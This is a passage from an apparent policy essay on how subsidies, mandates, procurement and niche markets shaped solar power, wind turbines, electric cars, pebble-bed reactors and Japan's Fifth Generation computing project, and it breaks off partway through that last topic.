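Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, made the first modern silicon solar cells in 1954. According to MacroPolo, fossil fuels were so much cheaper that the cells had virtually no market except NASA's satellites. Satellites can't plug into a grid, so solar cells were worth buying for them even when the electricity cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour. The US space programme and Department of Defense made up more than half of the world market for solar cells in the 1960s and 1970s (Nemet 2012, *Solar Photovoltaics*).

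After the oil shock of 1973, the US government also funded research, spending over a billion dollars on solar cells between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Almost all of the twenty most important improvements in the technology date from that decade. Then energy prices fell and the Reagan administration lost interest. The industry kept growing by selling to people who needed a little power in remote places, such as the owners of telephone relay stations and houses far from the grid. Japanese electronics companies put cells into calculators and watches. None of these markets depended on government support, and Nemet thinks such niches were the most effective.

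In 1994 Japan began the first large subsidy programme for rooftop panels. About 200,000 households took part before it ended in 2005. The subsidy shrank to zero over ten years, much like the controlled phase-out that strategic niche management recommends. Manufacturers could plan factories around the subsidy. California's incentives in the early 1980s were generous but could disappear suddenly, which made them less useful to anyone considering a large investment.

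Germany followed in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, which lets anyone who generates renewable electricity sell it to the grid at a guaranteed price, usually for many years and well above the market rate. The tariff quadrupled the market for solar panels, and German engineering firms began to make machines specifically for producing them. Germany's price supports cost about $200 billion, according to PBS Wisconsin's summary of a talk by Nemet.

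Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all trained in Australia, built the first gigawatt-scale solar factories in the 2000s, and from 2013 China was also the largest market. Nemet interviewed 75 people in 18 countries for *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) and concluded that the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China each made a distinct contribution. Solar power took six decades to become cheap, and he argues that governments could have sped this up.

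### The learning curve and its price

Economists often describe falling costs with a learning curve:

$$C(x) = C_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $C_0$ is the unit cost when producers have made $x_0$ units in total, and $C(x)$ is the unit cost once they have made $x$. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by the same percentage, $1 - 2^{-b}$, called the learning rate. For solar modules (the finished panels), the learning rate has been about 20 per cent since the 1970s.

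Suppose a new technology costs $4 per watt and its established rival costs $1. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so the number of doublings needed to break even is

$$n = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 1.25} \approx 6.2$$

Producers must therefore make about $2^{6.2}$, or some 74, times as much as they had made at the start. If buyers will pay only the rival's price, $P$, someone has to cover the difference on every unit until then:

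$$S = \int_{x_0}^{x^*} \left(C(x) - P\right) dx$$

where $x^*$ is cumulative production at break-even. If producers start with one gigawatt (a billion watts), the subsidy, $S$, comes to about $30 billion. Around three-fifths of it falls due after the cost has dropped below $2. The subsidy on each watt is small by then, but sales are enormous. A programme can therefore become most expensive just when it is close to succeeding, and a government that judges it by its annual bill may stop too early.

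The rival technology usually gets cheaper too. If its price were $0.50 instead of $1, the newcomer would need 9.3 doublings, or nearly 640 times its initial production, to break even, and the subsidy would be about $146 billion. A lower learning rate matters just as much. At 10 per cent, breaking even with a rival at $1 would take about 13 doublings, or more than 9,000 times the initial production. An early subsidy is partly a bet on the learning rate, because nobody knows a new technology's rate in advance.

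A new technology needs less subsidy when some customers will pay more for it than its rival costs. Solar cells first became cheaper through sales for satellites and calculators, with little or no subsidy. Governments can also overpay. Between 2005 and 2007, solar prices rose even though production was growing fast. Nemet attributes roughly half of the increase to more expensive materials and most of the rest to generous subsidies that let buyers pay more.

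A learning curve also can't show that production caused the fall in cost. Suppose production doubles every three years, while scientific progress cuts costs by 20 per cent every three years regardless of production. The data would show costs falling by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, but subsidising production would not make them fall any faster.

### How much of the fall was due to policy?

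This possibility is the basis of the sceptical view that subsidies changed little and that solar power became cheap because technology in general improved. To test it, researchers have to look at what changed inside the panels and the factories. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, started from an engineering equation, which in simplified form is

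$$\text{cost per watt} = \frac{\text{silicon} + \text{other materials} + \text{factory costs}}{\text{power output} \times \text{share of output without faults}}$$

A solar module cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars.

Many things changed at once, so the researchers needed a rule for dividing up the credit. For each part of the cost, they multiplied a kind of average of its starting and final values by the logarithm of the change in each variable. From 1980 to 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that modules turned into electricity rose from 8 to 13 per cent. Higher efficiency lowers every part of the cost per watt, and the averages for the three parts add up to about $12.30. Multiplying this by $\ln(13/8)$, or 0.49, gives about $6 of the $25 fall. The full results, with the broader cause the researchers assigned to each change, were:

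| Change | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | Half research, half scale |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | Chip industry, then scale |
| Less silicon per module | 15% | 8% | Research |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% | Research |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | Scale |
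| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | Production experience |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | Unclear |

Over the whole period, research and development accounted for 59 per cent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 per cent and routine production experience for 7 per cent. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that policies which enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, had prompted all of the economies of scale and production experience, as well as the half of the research that companies paid for. Together, these account for about 60 per cent of the fall. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would still be nearly 30 per cent. Both figures exclude publicly funded research, which is also a form of public policy.

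The 60 per cent is a rough estimate. The even split between public and private research is based on spending, and a dollar of public research may have achieved more or less than a dollar of private research. The calculation also counts sales of calculators and telephone relay stations as an effect of policy, although governments did not subsidise them. The results also depend on the cost equation. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46 per cent of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8 per cent here, mainly because he assumed that factory size affected the cost of materials as well as other costs.

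Measuring the fall in dollars gives the early years most of the weight, because $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, when Germany's tariff had barely begun. But the remaining $3 fall, between 2001 and 2012, cut the cost of solar power by three quarters, to a level at which it could begin to compete with other sources on the grid. Larger factories contributed most to the fall in those years. The typical factory grew from 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000, and companies build factories that large only if they expect enough customers. Calculators and remote houses seem unlikely to have provided that many.

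The sceptics are right that the solar industry relied heavily on other industries. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon that the chip industry had rejected, and they sliced it with wire saws adapted from the tyre industry. But Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry contributed at most 23 per cent of the fall in cost. The remaining share is too large for it to be plausible that subsidies changed little. It is harder to rule out that solar power would eventually have become cheap without subsidies, because a breakdown of what happened can't show what would have happened otherwise. The most defensible conclusion is that policy made solar power cheap much earlier, though these figures don't show how many years earlier.

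### What has it replaced?

Since 2010 the cost of electricity from new solar plants has fallen by 89 per cent, and from new onshore wind farms by 71 per cent, to $33 per MWh. Dardour and colleagues calculate that more than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. The decline has slowed, and solar costs did not fall between 2024 and 2025. Part of the recent drop may not last. Solar module prices fell by about two-thirds from 2022 to 2024, mainly because excess factory capacity in China pushed them close to the cost of production.

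Use has grown even faster than costs have fallen. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that solar panels generated 256 terawatt-hours in 2015, 1,333 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and wind turbines supplied slightly less. All renewables, including hydropower, supplied 33.8 per cent and overtook coal, which supplied 33.0 per cent. Electricity from fossil fuels fell by 0.2 per cent, although total demand grew by 2.8 per cent.

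Sceptics point to total energy use, which includes fuel for vehicles, heating and industry. Fossil fuels still supplied 86.2 per cent of it in 2025, and the world used more coal than ever before, according to Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. They note that this measure overstates the contribution of fossil fuels because it counts all the energy in the fuel, about two-thirds of which escapes as waste heat, but only the electricity produced by solar and wind. Even so, renewables have mostly met new demand and have only begun to reduce fossil fuel use worldwide. The policy has so far only partly succeeded in displacing the riskier technology, 25 years after Germany introduced its tariff.

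### Why Denmark's small turbines won

Wind power allows a better comparison of policies because several countries started at about the same time and chose different methods. Between 1975 and 1988 the US government spent twenty times as much on wind research as Denmark did. Yet by 1990 Danish companies made better turbines and supplied 45 per cent of the world's capacity (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010, *Creating Technological Momentum*).

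Nearly half of US federal spending on wind research in the 1970s went to the Mod programme, which NASA and the Department of Energy ran together. It aimed for turbines of 3 to 5 megawatts, when turbines on sale produced about 100 kilowatts. Officials expected large industrial companies to build them and electricity utilities, which were used to big power stations, to buy them. In 1979 almost 90 per cent of the Department of Energy's wind funding went to eight aerospace and defence contractors. Their engineers sought light materials and high aerodynamic efficiency, as they would for an aircraft. They paid less attention to reliability, and the blades suffered fatigue fractures.

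West Germany made a similar leap with Growian, a 3-megawatt machine with a rotor 100 metres across. Seifried and Witzel, in *Wind power*, calculate that it was about 55 times larger than the biggest turbines then in series production. According to Wind-Works' *Growian I and II*, the planned tower was too tall for existing cranes, and the final cost was nearly double the estimate. Growian ran for a total of 420 hours between 1983 and 1987 before its owners had to demolish it.

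Danish manufacturers went from building turbines of about 22 kilowatts to building 500-kilowatt ones by the end of the 1980s. *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies* (Neij and Andersen, 2012) describes how the government helped. From 1979 the state subsidised both the purchase of turbines and the electricity they produced, which unexpectedly brought in farmers and small businesses. A test station at the Risø national laboratory certified turbines and advised manufacturers on how to fix them. The Netherlands also had subsidies and a test station, but its manufacturers competed without this advice and learned less from one another.

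The larger programmes produced less mainly because they gave engineers few chances to learn. Small turbines are cheap to repair, and manufacturers can correct a fault in the next model, which in Denmark came every two or three years. A fault in Growian stopped the entire experiment. The Danish owners also lived near their machines and shared what they found. In the United States, one research director complained that his company's only feedback came as lawsuits.

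Subsidies for buyers could not make up for this. In the early 1980s, California's tax incentives created a market so large that by 1986 the state had about 90 per cent of the world's wind capacity. American companies rushed untested designs into production, and in 1985 only 38 per cent of their turbines worked properly, compared with 98 per cent of well-run Danish ones. Many buyers had already turned to Denmark. According to Wind-Works' *IV. European Experience*, European companies shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States at the 1985 peak, most of them Danish.

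Garud and Karnøe, in *Bricolage versus breakthrough*, see this as a contrast between improvising with what is at hand and aiming for a single great advance. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, adds that Danish wind power grew out of accumulated experiments and struggles more than "grand political initiatives". *Changing the view of wind power development*, however, argues that science-based research was ultimately decisive for Denmark's long-term success. Large turbines also proved viable after two decades of smaller steps, and manufacturers were selling 3-megawatt models by the late 1990s.

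These steps took time to lower costs substantially. The cost per kilowatt of a Danish turbine fell by only 5 per cent from 1980 to 1985, and an official who reviewed the programme on cost alone that year might well have closed it. By 2000, the cost per kilowatt had fallen by 50 per cent from its 1980 level, and the cost of the electricity by 70 per cent.

### What made solar and wind easier to support

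Solar panels and early wind turbines were small, and manufacturers made many copies of each. A typical solar factory in 2012 made more than three million modules a year, so a slight improvement in the process paid for itself quickly. The same panel works on a roof or in a desert. The largest solar installations are a billion times larger than the smallest, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, and this range of sizes let the industry serve tiny markets long before it could build power stations.

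Electricity is also a standard product. A kettle works equally well on solar power and coal power, so users had nothing to learn or give up when the source changed. A government could therefore pay for each kilowatt-hour recorded by a meter and leave companies to find the best way to produce it. The main difference is that solar and wind depend on the weather, but this hardly mattered while they supplied a small share of the grid's electricity, and by the time it mattered, batteries were becoming cheap.

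Early buyers had their own reasons to pay extra for solar power. Satellite operators had no better option, and some Japanese and German households wanted to help the environment and be seen doing so. Nemet calls solar power fortunate because not every technology has niche markets that need no government support.

Knowledge and equipment crossed borders easily. When the United States lost interest, Japan and Germany continued, so the technology didn't depend on continued support from any one government. But the countries that paid for its development did not always get the manufacturing industry. American research helped manufacturers everywhere, California's incentives helped Danish companies, and Germany's tariff helped create the market that Chinese factories later supplied. This was very good for the climate, but a government that mainly wants jobs at home may be unwilling to pay for such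 policies.

Public support can also entrench the first successful version of a new technology. Crystalline silicon panels have dominated the market for decades, even though thin-film panels use less material and are easier to mass-produce. A subsidy paid per kilowatt-hour mostly goes to whichever panel is already cheapest. Nemet therefore recommends funding research into newer types of panel even while sales of the established type are growing.

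## Why did battery cars succeed after earlier protected experiments failed?

In the 1990s, protection from European cities and California helped to put several thousand battery cars on the road, but no mass market followed. After 2010 governments tried again with many of the same tools, and in November 2026 battery cars made up 97.7 per cent of new cars in Norway, as *Gut 20.000 neue E-Autos* (2026) reports. The biggest difference the second time was a much better battery, which the electronics industry had spent two decades improving for its own purposes.

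### Four trials in the 1990s

Some of the founders of strategic niche management later compared four trials of European electric vehicles:

| Trial | Vehicles | Protection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rügen, Germany, 1992–96 | 60 converted cars, vans and buses | Public money for almost half the cost; free use | Manufacturers took the vehicles back |
| La Rochelle, France, 1993–95 | 50 converted Peugeots and Citroëns | Low rents, reserved parking, public chargers | Small-scale production, mostly for company fleets |
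| Oslo and San Francisco Bay, 1995–98 | About 100 purpose-built two-seaters | Norwegian grants and loans; cheap rental | The maker went bankrupt and Ford bought it |
| Mendrisio, Switzerland, from 1995 | 396 by 2001, about half of them scooters and bicycles | Up to 60 per cent off the price | Sales that depended on the subsidy |

The Rügen experiment was the most expensive, at about €500,000 per vehicle. The German research ministry and the carmakers mainly wanted to test advanced batteries, and they found that sodium-sulphur batteries, a promising type, kept breaking down. Their conditions for joining excluded small firms that built light, slow vehicles, so nobody tested whether such vehicles would be practical with ordinary batteries.

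The drivers in La Rochelle were much happier, and half of them bought the car they had tested. Peugeot-Citroën hoped to sell 2,000 a year, rising to 10,000 by 2000, but sold 1,300 in 1996 and 800 in 1997, despite large subsidies. The researchers explained that the drivers had come to like the car only after months of use, once they had learned to plan their trips and keep it for town, while customers in a showroom compared it with a petrol car. The company had missed this because it assumed it was selling an ordinary second car.

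In Mendrisio, the organisers hoped residents would drive light vehicles on short trips and take public transport on long ones. But they also had a sales target, which they met partly by turning to conversions from established carmakers. Most buyers reported no change in how much they needed to travel.

Better learning might have helped each trial, but it would not have fixed the weakness they shared, which was the batteries. Drivers in La Rochelle named short range as the car's only drawback, drivers in California complained about range too, and in Mendrisio the batteries performed erratically. Batteries were also the main reason the cars cost so much.

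### California orders a technology

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, required cars with no exhaust emissions to make up 2 per cent of large manufacturers' sales in the state in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. Manufacturers faced a fine of $5,000 for each car they fell short. This approach is called technology forcing because it makes companies develop something they cannot yet supply at an acceptable price. Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) explains that regulators expected batteries to become better and cheaper quickly.

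California's mandate prompted a Norwegian plastics company to start the firm that built the Oslo two-seaters, and it made German carmakers take electric cars more seriously. But batteries did not improve fast enough, and in 1996 the board dropped its targets for the years before 2003. It later gave partial credit for very clean petrol cars, and in 2001 it cut the share of cars that had to be entirely emission-free to 2 per cent. According to a policy summary titled *California*, a lawsuit then stopped the board from enforcing the 2001 rules, and the parties settled only after the board amended the rules again in 2003. The amended rules let large manufacturers meet the strictest requirement by building about 250 hydrogen cars between them by 2008. General Motors, which had made about 1,100 electric EV1s, took the cars back from the drivers who leased them and crushed most of them.

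The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) concluded that the programme had done little to make companies improve the cost or performance of batteries. One reason may be that manufacturers expected the board to relax the target. *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* describes reviews every two years, which let the board respond to evidence but also gave the industry a chance to argue that the target was impossible. However, a board that never relaxed the target could have fined companies for failing to invent a battery that nobody knew how to make.

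But the board never abolished the mandate, and its tradable credits mattered more than the original deadlines. A carmaker earned credits for each emission-free car and could sell any it didn't need. Suppose a long-range electric car earns three credits and manufacturers need credits equal to 10 per cent of their sales. A small company that sells 1,000 such cars then has enough credits to cover 30,000 petrol cars made by its competitors. The competitors pay for the credits, so the rule subsidises the newcomer without costing the state anything.

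Tesla was the main beneficiary. Its *First Quarter 2013 Shareholder Letter* (2013) reported the company's first quarterly profit, $11 million, and $68 million from selling these credits. That was almost $14,000 for every car it delivered, and without the credits Tesla would have lost about $57 million. Its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) reported another $6.5 billion from regulatory credits from 2023 to 2025, by then from several governments' programmes. The mandate had failed to produce a good battery, but it was still in place when one became available, and it helped a company using that battery survive.

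### A battery from camcorders and laptops

Sony put the first lithium-ion batteries on sale in 1991, for camcorders. If the cells cost $2,000 per kilowatt-hour, a 10-watt-hour camcorder battery would need $20 worth, a small part of the camera's price, while a 50-kilowatt-hour car battery would need $100,000 worth. Electronics companies could therefore afford lithium-ion batteries long before carmakers could, and they valued the same qualities that a car needs, above all low weight. Camera and laptop buyers provided an early market for these batteries, as satellite operators had for solar cells.

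The cost of the batteries fell by 97 per cent in the three decades after their introduction, according to MIT News. Researchers quoted by MIT Climate attribute most of the fall to research and development, much of it done after the batteries were on sale. Sales to electronics companies gave manufacturers a reason to keep doing that research.

Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, ran on 6,831 cells of the type used in laptops. Its battery stored nearly 120 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 30 for the lead-acid battery in the first EV1. No electric-car trial had produced this improvement.

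Governments had also tried to develop a better car battery by funding research directly. The US Department of Energy set up a well-funded research consortium with the carmakers, and Germany's research ministry had spent 120 million marks on battery development before Rügen. But the battery that eventually succeeded already had millions of customers in another industry. California's regulators were right that batteries would improve, but they could hardly have known when. Even much later, *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) found that published learning rates ranged from 14 to 30 per cent. Simple projections from the underlying price data gave dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour.

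### Norway and China

In Norway, the same protection achieved little until the battery was ready. Electric cars were already exempt from taxes in the 1990s, and their drivers paid no toll to enter Oslo. Yet the country had only about 300 of them in 1999. Norway later added an exemption from value added tax and access to bus lanes, but electric cars still made up less than 1 per cent of car sales in 2010. Carmakers then began to sell models with lithium-ion batteries, and by 2020 electric cars made up more than half of sales.

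The package worked largely because Norway taxes other cars heavily. In a comparison by the Norwegian EV Association, a petrol Volkswagen Golf cost €22,046 before tax and the electric version €33,037. After tax, the petrol car cost €34,076 and the electric one €33,286. This is a clear case of stretch-and-transform, because Norway made the electric car competitive by changing the rules in its favour. Buyers in Germany could choose from much the same models, but only 19 per cent of new cars there were electric in 2025, compared with 96 per cent in Norway. The gap is good evidence that policy mattered a great deal once the technology worked, although Norway is also rich and has cheap hydroelectricity.

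Norway's support for electric cars was expensive. The finance ministry put the lost revenue at nearly 40 billion kroner, or about $4 billion, in 2022 alone. The economist Katalin Springel estimated that from 2010 to 2015, every 100 million kroner of purchase incentives led to 387 extra electric cars, or about 258,000 kroner per car. The same amount spent on charging stations led to 835 extra cars, though this advantage shrank as spending grew.

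The results for commercial vehicles are much weaker. In August 2026, 98.7 per cent of new cars in Norway were electric, compared with 44.9 per cent of new vans (Ackx, 2026, *Norway's new cars are 98.7% electric. Its new vans are 44.9%*). Businesses can usually reclaim VAT on a van, so a VAT exemption is worth little to them. Electric lorries made up 25 per cent of new lorry sales in the first eleven months of 2026, with grants of up to 60 per cent of the extra cost (Øvrebø, 2026, *Hver fjerde nye lastebil elektrisk i år*). Only 5.8 per cent of the lorries on Norwegian roads are electric, because owners replace them slowly.

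China supported manufacturers as well as buyers. It began in 2009 with trials in selected cities, mostly of buses and other public vehicles, then subsidised private purchases. Beijing and Shanghai made it much easier to get a number plate for an electric car than for a petrol one. For several years, only cars with batteries from approved suppliers, all of them Chinese, qualified for the main subsidy. The government repeatedly raised the range and energy density a car needed to qualify. It ended the purchase subsidy in 2022, but manufacturers still had to sell electric cars under a credit system modelled on California's.

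Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated total Chinese support at $231 billion from 2009 to 2023. Support per car fell from almost $14,000 in 2018 to less than $4,600 in 2023. Some of the money was wasted, and in 2016 the finance ministry accused five bus makers of fraudulently claiming about a billion yuan. But in 2025 more than half of the new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids. China also gained an export industry. Chinese brands took 20.2 per cent of Norway's new-car market in November 2026 (Haberler, *Çinli otomobil markaları Norveç'te kasımda araç tescillerinin yüzde 20,2'sini aldı*, 2026), so Norwegian tax exemptions now partly support Chinese factories.

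### Better Place and hydrogen

Some alternatives to petrol failed despite protection and money. Better Place, founded in 2007, tried to overcome the short range of battery cars by building stations where a machine would replace an empty battery with a full one in about five minutes. It raised about $850 million and started in Israel and Denmark, which both taxed electric cars much less than petrol ones. Renault planned to sell 100,000 compatible cars in the two countries by 2016, but Better Place had put fewer than 1,500 on the road when it filed for liquidation in May 2013.

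The battery-swapping company Better Place mainly lacked carmakers to work with. A swapping station can serve only cars with a compatible battery, and Renault was the only manufacturer to supply such a car, a single model of saloon. Other manufacturers had little reason to let an outside company dictate the design of their cars' most important component. The Chinese carmaker NIO has since built more than 3,000 swapping stations, but it also designs the cars that use them.

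Some of the world's largest carmakers supported hydrogen cars. These cars carry a fuel cell, which turns hydrogen into electricity, and drivers can refuel in minutes. When Toyota launched the Mirai in 2014, Japan's government paid about 2 million yen of its 7.2 million yen price. Japan aimed to have 200,000 hydrogen cars by 2025 but had fewer than 10,000. California set aside up to $20 million a year to build at least 100 hydrogen filling stations, but only about half that many were operating a decade later. Global sales of hydrogen vehicles were roughly 13,000 in 2024, compared with more than 17 million for electric cars and plug-in hybrids. Shell closed its hydrogen stations for cars in California that year, and in 2025 Stellantis and General Motors stopped developing new hydrogen fuel cells for vehicles.

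Fuel cells had no equivalent of the laptop, a product with millions of buyers who would pay for early versions of the technology. Hydrogen cars also needed new filling stations before anyone could use them, whereas the drivers in La Rochelle could charge at home. Making hydrogen from electricity, compressing it and converting it back loses around two-thirds of the energy, so a battery car goes two to three times as far as a hydrogen car on the same electricity. Subsidies could have paid for more stations, but they could not have removed most of that loss.

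### What happens when the protection ends?

The American government withdrew much of its support in 2025. A new law ended the $7,500 tax credit for buyers on 30 September and removed the fines that had made federal fuel-economy credits valuable. Michigan Public (2026) reports that electric-car sales rose sharply over the summer as buyers hurried to claim the tax credit, then dropped. Cox Automotive estimates that the electric share of new cars fell from about 10.5 per cent in the third quarter to about 6 per cent in the fourth. Some people had bought early to get the credit, so sales in the first few months after it ended exaggerate the effect of losing it. In Ukraine, where taxes on electric cars rose in 2026, sales of new ones fell by two-thirds, according to Auto24's *Електрокари захопили 98% ринку Норвегії* (2026).

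Germany's experience suggests that such a fall need not last. The government ended its purchase subsidy in December 2023 with almost no notice, and sales of electric cars fell by 27 per cent in 2024. Sales rose by 43 per cent in 2025, to slightly above their 2023 level. By then cheaper models were available, and European limits on average emissions still required carmakers to sell electric cars. Norway began to charge VAT on the most expensive electric cars in 2023, when electric cars as a whole already had about four-fifths of the market, and their share kept rising. But Norway kept its heavy taxes on petrol cars, so it had withdrawn only part of its support.

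When California retreated from its mandate in the 1990s, battery cars almost disappeared there, because nobody would have made them without it. By 2025, a retreat in one country could no longer have that effect, since Chinese, European and American factories were all producing the cars for other markets, but it could still change what companies built next. Ford announced $19.5 billion of charges in December 2025 and stopped making its electric pickup truck. The same month, the European Commission proposed that carmakers cut new-car emissions by 90 per cent by 2035, instead of the 100 per cent already in law. Electric car sales were still growing in Europe, but the proposal rewarded manufacturers that had delayed investment in the hope of a weaker target, as California's retreat had done in 1996.

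## What happened when governments backed alternative reactors and software?

Solar panels and battery cars eventually became good enough for ordinary buyers to want them. In nuclear power and computing, governments backed several alternatives that never reached that point, including a reactor that can cool itself in an accident and a programming language that prevents many common errors. Two later efforts to make software safer went better, and users could adopt each of them one part at a time.

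### How a submarine engine became the standard reactor

Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced their dominance to the US Navy. Around 1950 engineers were still considering many other designs, which used gas, heavy water or liquid metal. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactors, needed one that would fit in a submarine, and a reactor cooled by pressurised water is compact. The *Nautilus* put to sea with one in 1955. A second submarine, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but it leaked, and the Navy replaced it with the water-cooled type.

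The government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Rickover's team adapted a reactor design meant for an aircraft carrier, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse won over electricity companies by selling whole power stations at fixed prices, often at a loss. By the time rival designs were ready for sale, light-water reactors were entrenched, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

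Public research money helped too. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission's research accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. The commission spent around 40 per cent of its research money on power reactors.

Cowan calls this a case of lock-in because light water had a reputation as the inferior technology. That judgement is debatable. Britain chose gas-cooled reactors instead, and one of its stations, Dungeness B, took more than 17 years from the start of construction to its first electricity. The case shows more clearly that procurement can set a standard. The Navy did not intend to choose one for the world's power stations, but its purchases did so because they came before any design had a lead.

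### A reactor that cools itself

The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 per cent of full power and still about 1 per cent several hours later. Most light-water reactors need pumps to carry this heat away. At Fukushima in 2011 a tsunami cut off the electricity for the cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted.

A pebble-bed reactor can cool down without pumps in an emergency. Its fuel is graphite balls about the size of billiard balls, each containing about 12,000 coated particles of uranium. In normal use, helium gas carries the heat away. If the helium stops flowing, the fuel heats up, which slows the chain reaction. The remaining heat escapes through the reactor walls before the particles get hot enough to leak.

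This works only because the reactor produces little heat for its size. In China's version, each cubic metre of the core produces about a thirtieth as much power as one in a pressurised-water reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. The owner therefore needs a much larger vessel for the same output, and more experience with the design won't remove that part of the performance penalty.

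Germany built the first pebble-bed reactor, the 15-megawatt AVR, which ran from 1966 to 1988. When its operators deliberately disabled both the cooling and the control systems, the reactor stabilised itself without damage and was running again after a few days (IAEA Bulletin, 1989). But everyday operation was difficult. *The checkered operational history of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors* (Ramana, 2016) describes pebbles more than 300°C hotter than the design allowed, radioactive graphite dust, and a leak that let in 27 tonnes of water and closed the plant for 15 months.

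The AVR still had the best record of any gas-cooled reactor of this family. It produced 62 per cent of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all the time, a measure called the load factor. The load factor was 41 per cent for the larger German reactor that followed, the 300-megawatt THTR, and 15 per cent for Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, a related design with fuel in blocks instead of pebbles. When Fort St. Vrain's owner decided to shut it down, *The New York Times* ran the headline "Safest Reactor Is Closing Because It Rarely Runs". In the mid-1970s, American electricity companies had considered building up to ten more gas-cooled reactors, but none of the contracts they signed led to a working plant.

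The THTR took 12 years to build and start up, entered commercial service in 1987 and stopped for good in 1988. In *The Situation of the THTR in October 1989*, Baumer (1989), a director of one of the utilities that owned it, attributed the shutdown to money and insisted that the reasons were "by no means technical". Inspectors had found 33 broken bolt heads among about 2,600 in the hot-gas ducts, but the safety authorities thought the reactor could keep running. The expected cost of dismantling the plant had risen from 180 million marks to 415 million in four years, and the governments that had promised to cover most of its losses had capped their help at 450 million. The only fuel manufacturer had stopped production, and nobody had agreed to finance a new factory.

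The director had an interest in defending the reactor, and his own figures partly undermine the claim. The financial plan was based on the plant being available 70 per cent of the time, but it was available 62 per cent of the time in 1987 and 52 per cent in 1988. A reliable reactor would have lost much less money. But light-water reactors also had poor early years, and they had enough customers to support fuel suppliers while engineers fixed the faults, whereas the THTR's supply chain depended on a single plant.

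South Africa took up the design in the late 1990s, hoping to export 20 reactors a year, but never built one. Fig (2010), in *Nuclear energy rethink?*, records that the estimated cost of a demonstration reactor and fuel plant rose from 1.1 billion rand in 1998 to 32 billion in 2009, while engineers changed the design five times. The government withdrew in 2010 after spending 8.67 billion rand, because the project had found neither a long-term investor nor a customer.

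China persisted for longer. It has run a small test reactor since 2000. In 2012 it started building the HTR-PM, a plant with two pebble-bed reactors and one turbine, and it put the plant into commercial operation in December 2023. In the summer of 2023, engineers switched off the active power supply to each reactor in turn while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down naturally. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported the tests as the first such demonstration at commercial scale. GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, says the HTR-PM therefore has inherently safe characteristics, which is a weaker claim than calling the whole reactor inherently safe.

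The test was a success, but the plant has done poorly as a source of electricity. Its power costs about 20 per cent more than that of China's pressurised-water reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1*, its load factor was 15.6 per cent in 2024 and 43.8 per cent in 2025, when the average for reactors worldwide was 83.7 per cent. In April 2025 the Chinese government approved ten new reactors, all water-cooled. Even the current expansion at the HTR-PM's own site uses two pressurised-water reactors.

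Safety failed to win a market mainly because nobody paid the owner extra for it. Regulators accept water reactors that have enough backup pumps and generators, so an electricity company can legally buy either a water reactor or a safer design, and it chooses by price and reliability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act also limits what owners must pay after an accident, which reduces the reward for buying a reactor less likely to have one. By the Department of Energy's very uncertain estimate, this protection was worth at least as much up to 2005 as all the Atomic Energy Commission's research on civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972.

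The design may still find a market because it can supply chemical plants with the steam they need, which is hotter than water reactors can produce. Power Magazine's *China's Advanced Nuclear Efforts Are Pushing Frontiers* describes a Chinese complex, under construction since January 2026, that combines two water reactors with one gas-cooled reactor to supply industrial steam. In strategic niche management, this would be a market niche that depends on heat instead of safety.

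### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In computing, the most ambitious attempt to start a different paradigm was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1982. It aimed to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. The project used logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. A new institute, ICOT, designed languages and special parallel machines for logic programming. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) over ten years, with about 100 young engineers.

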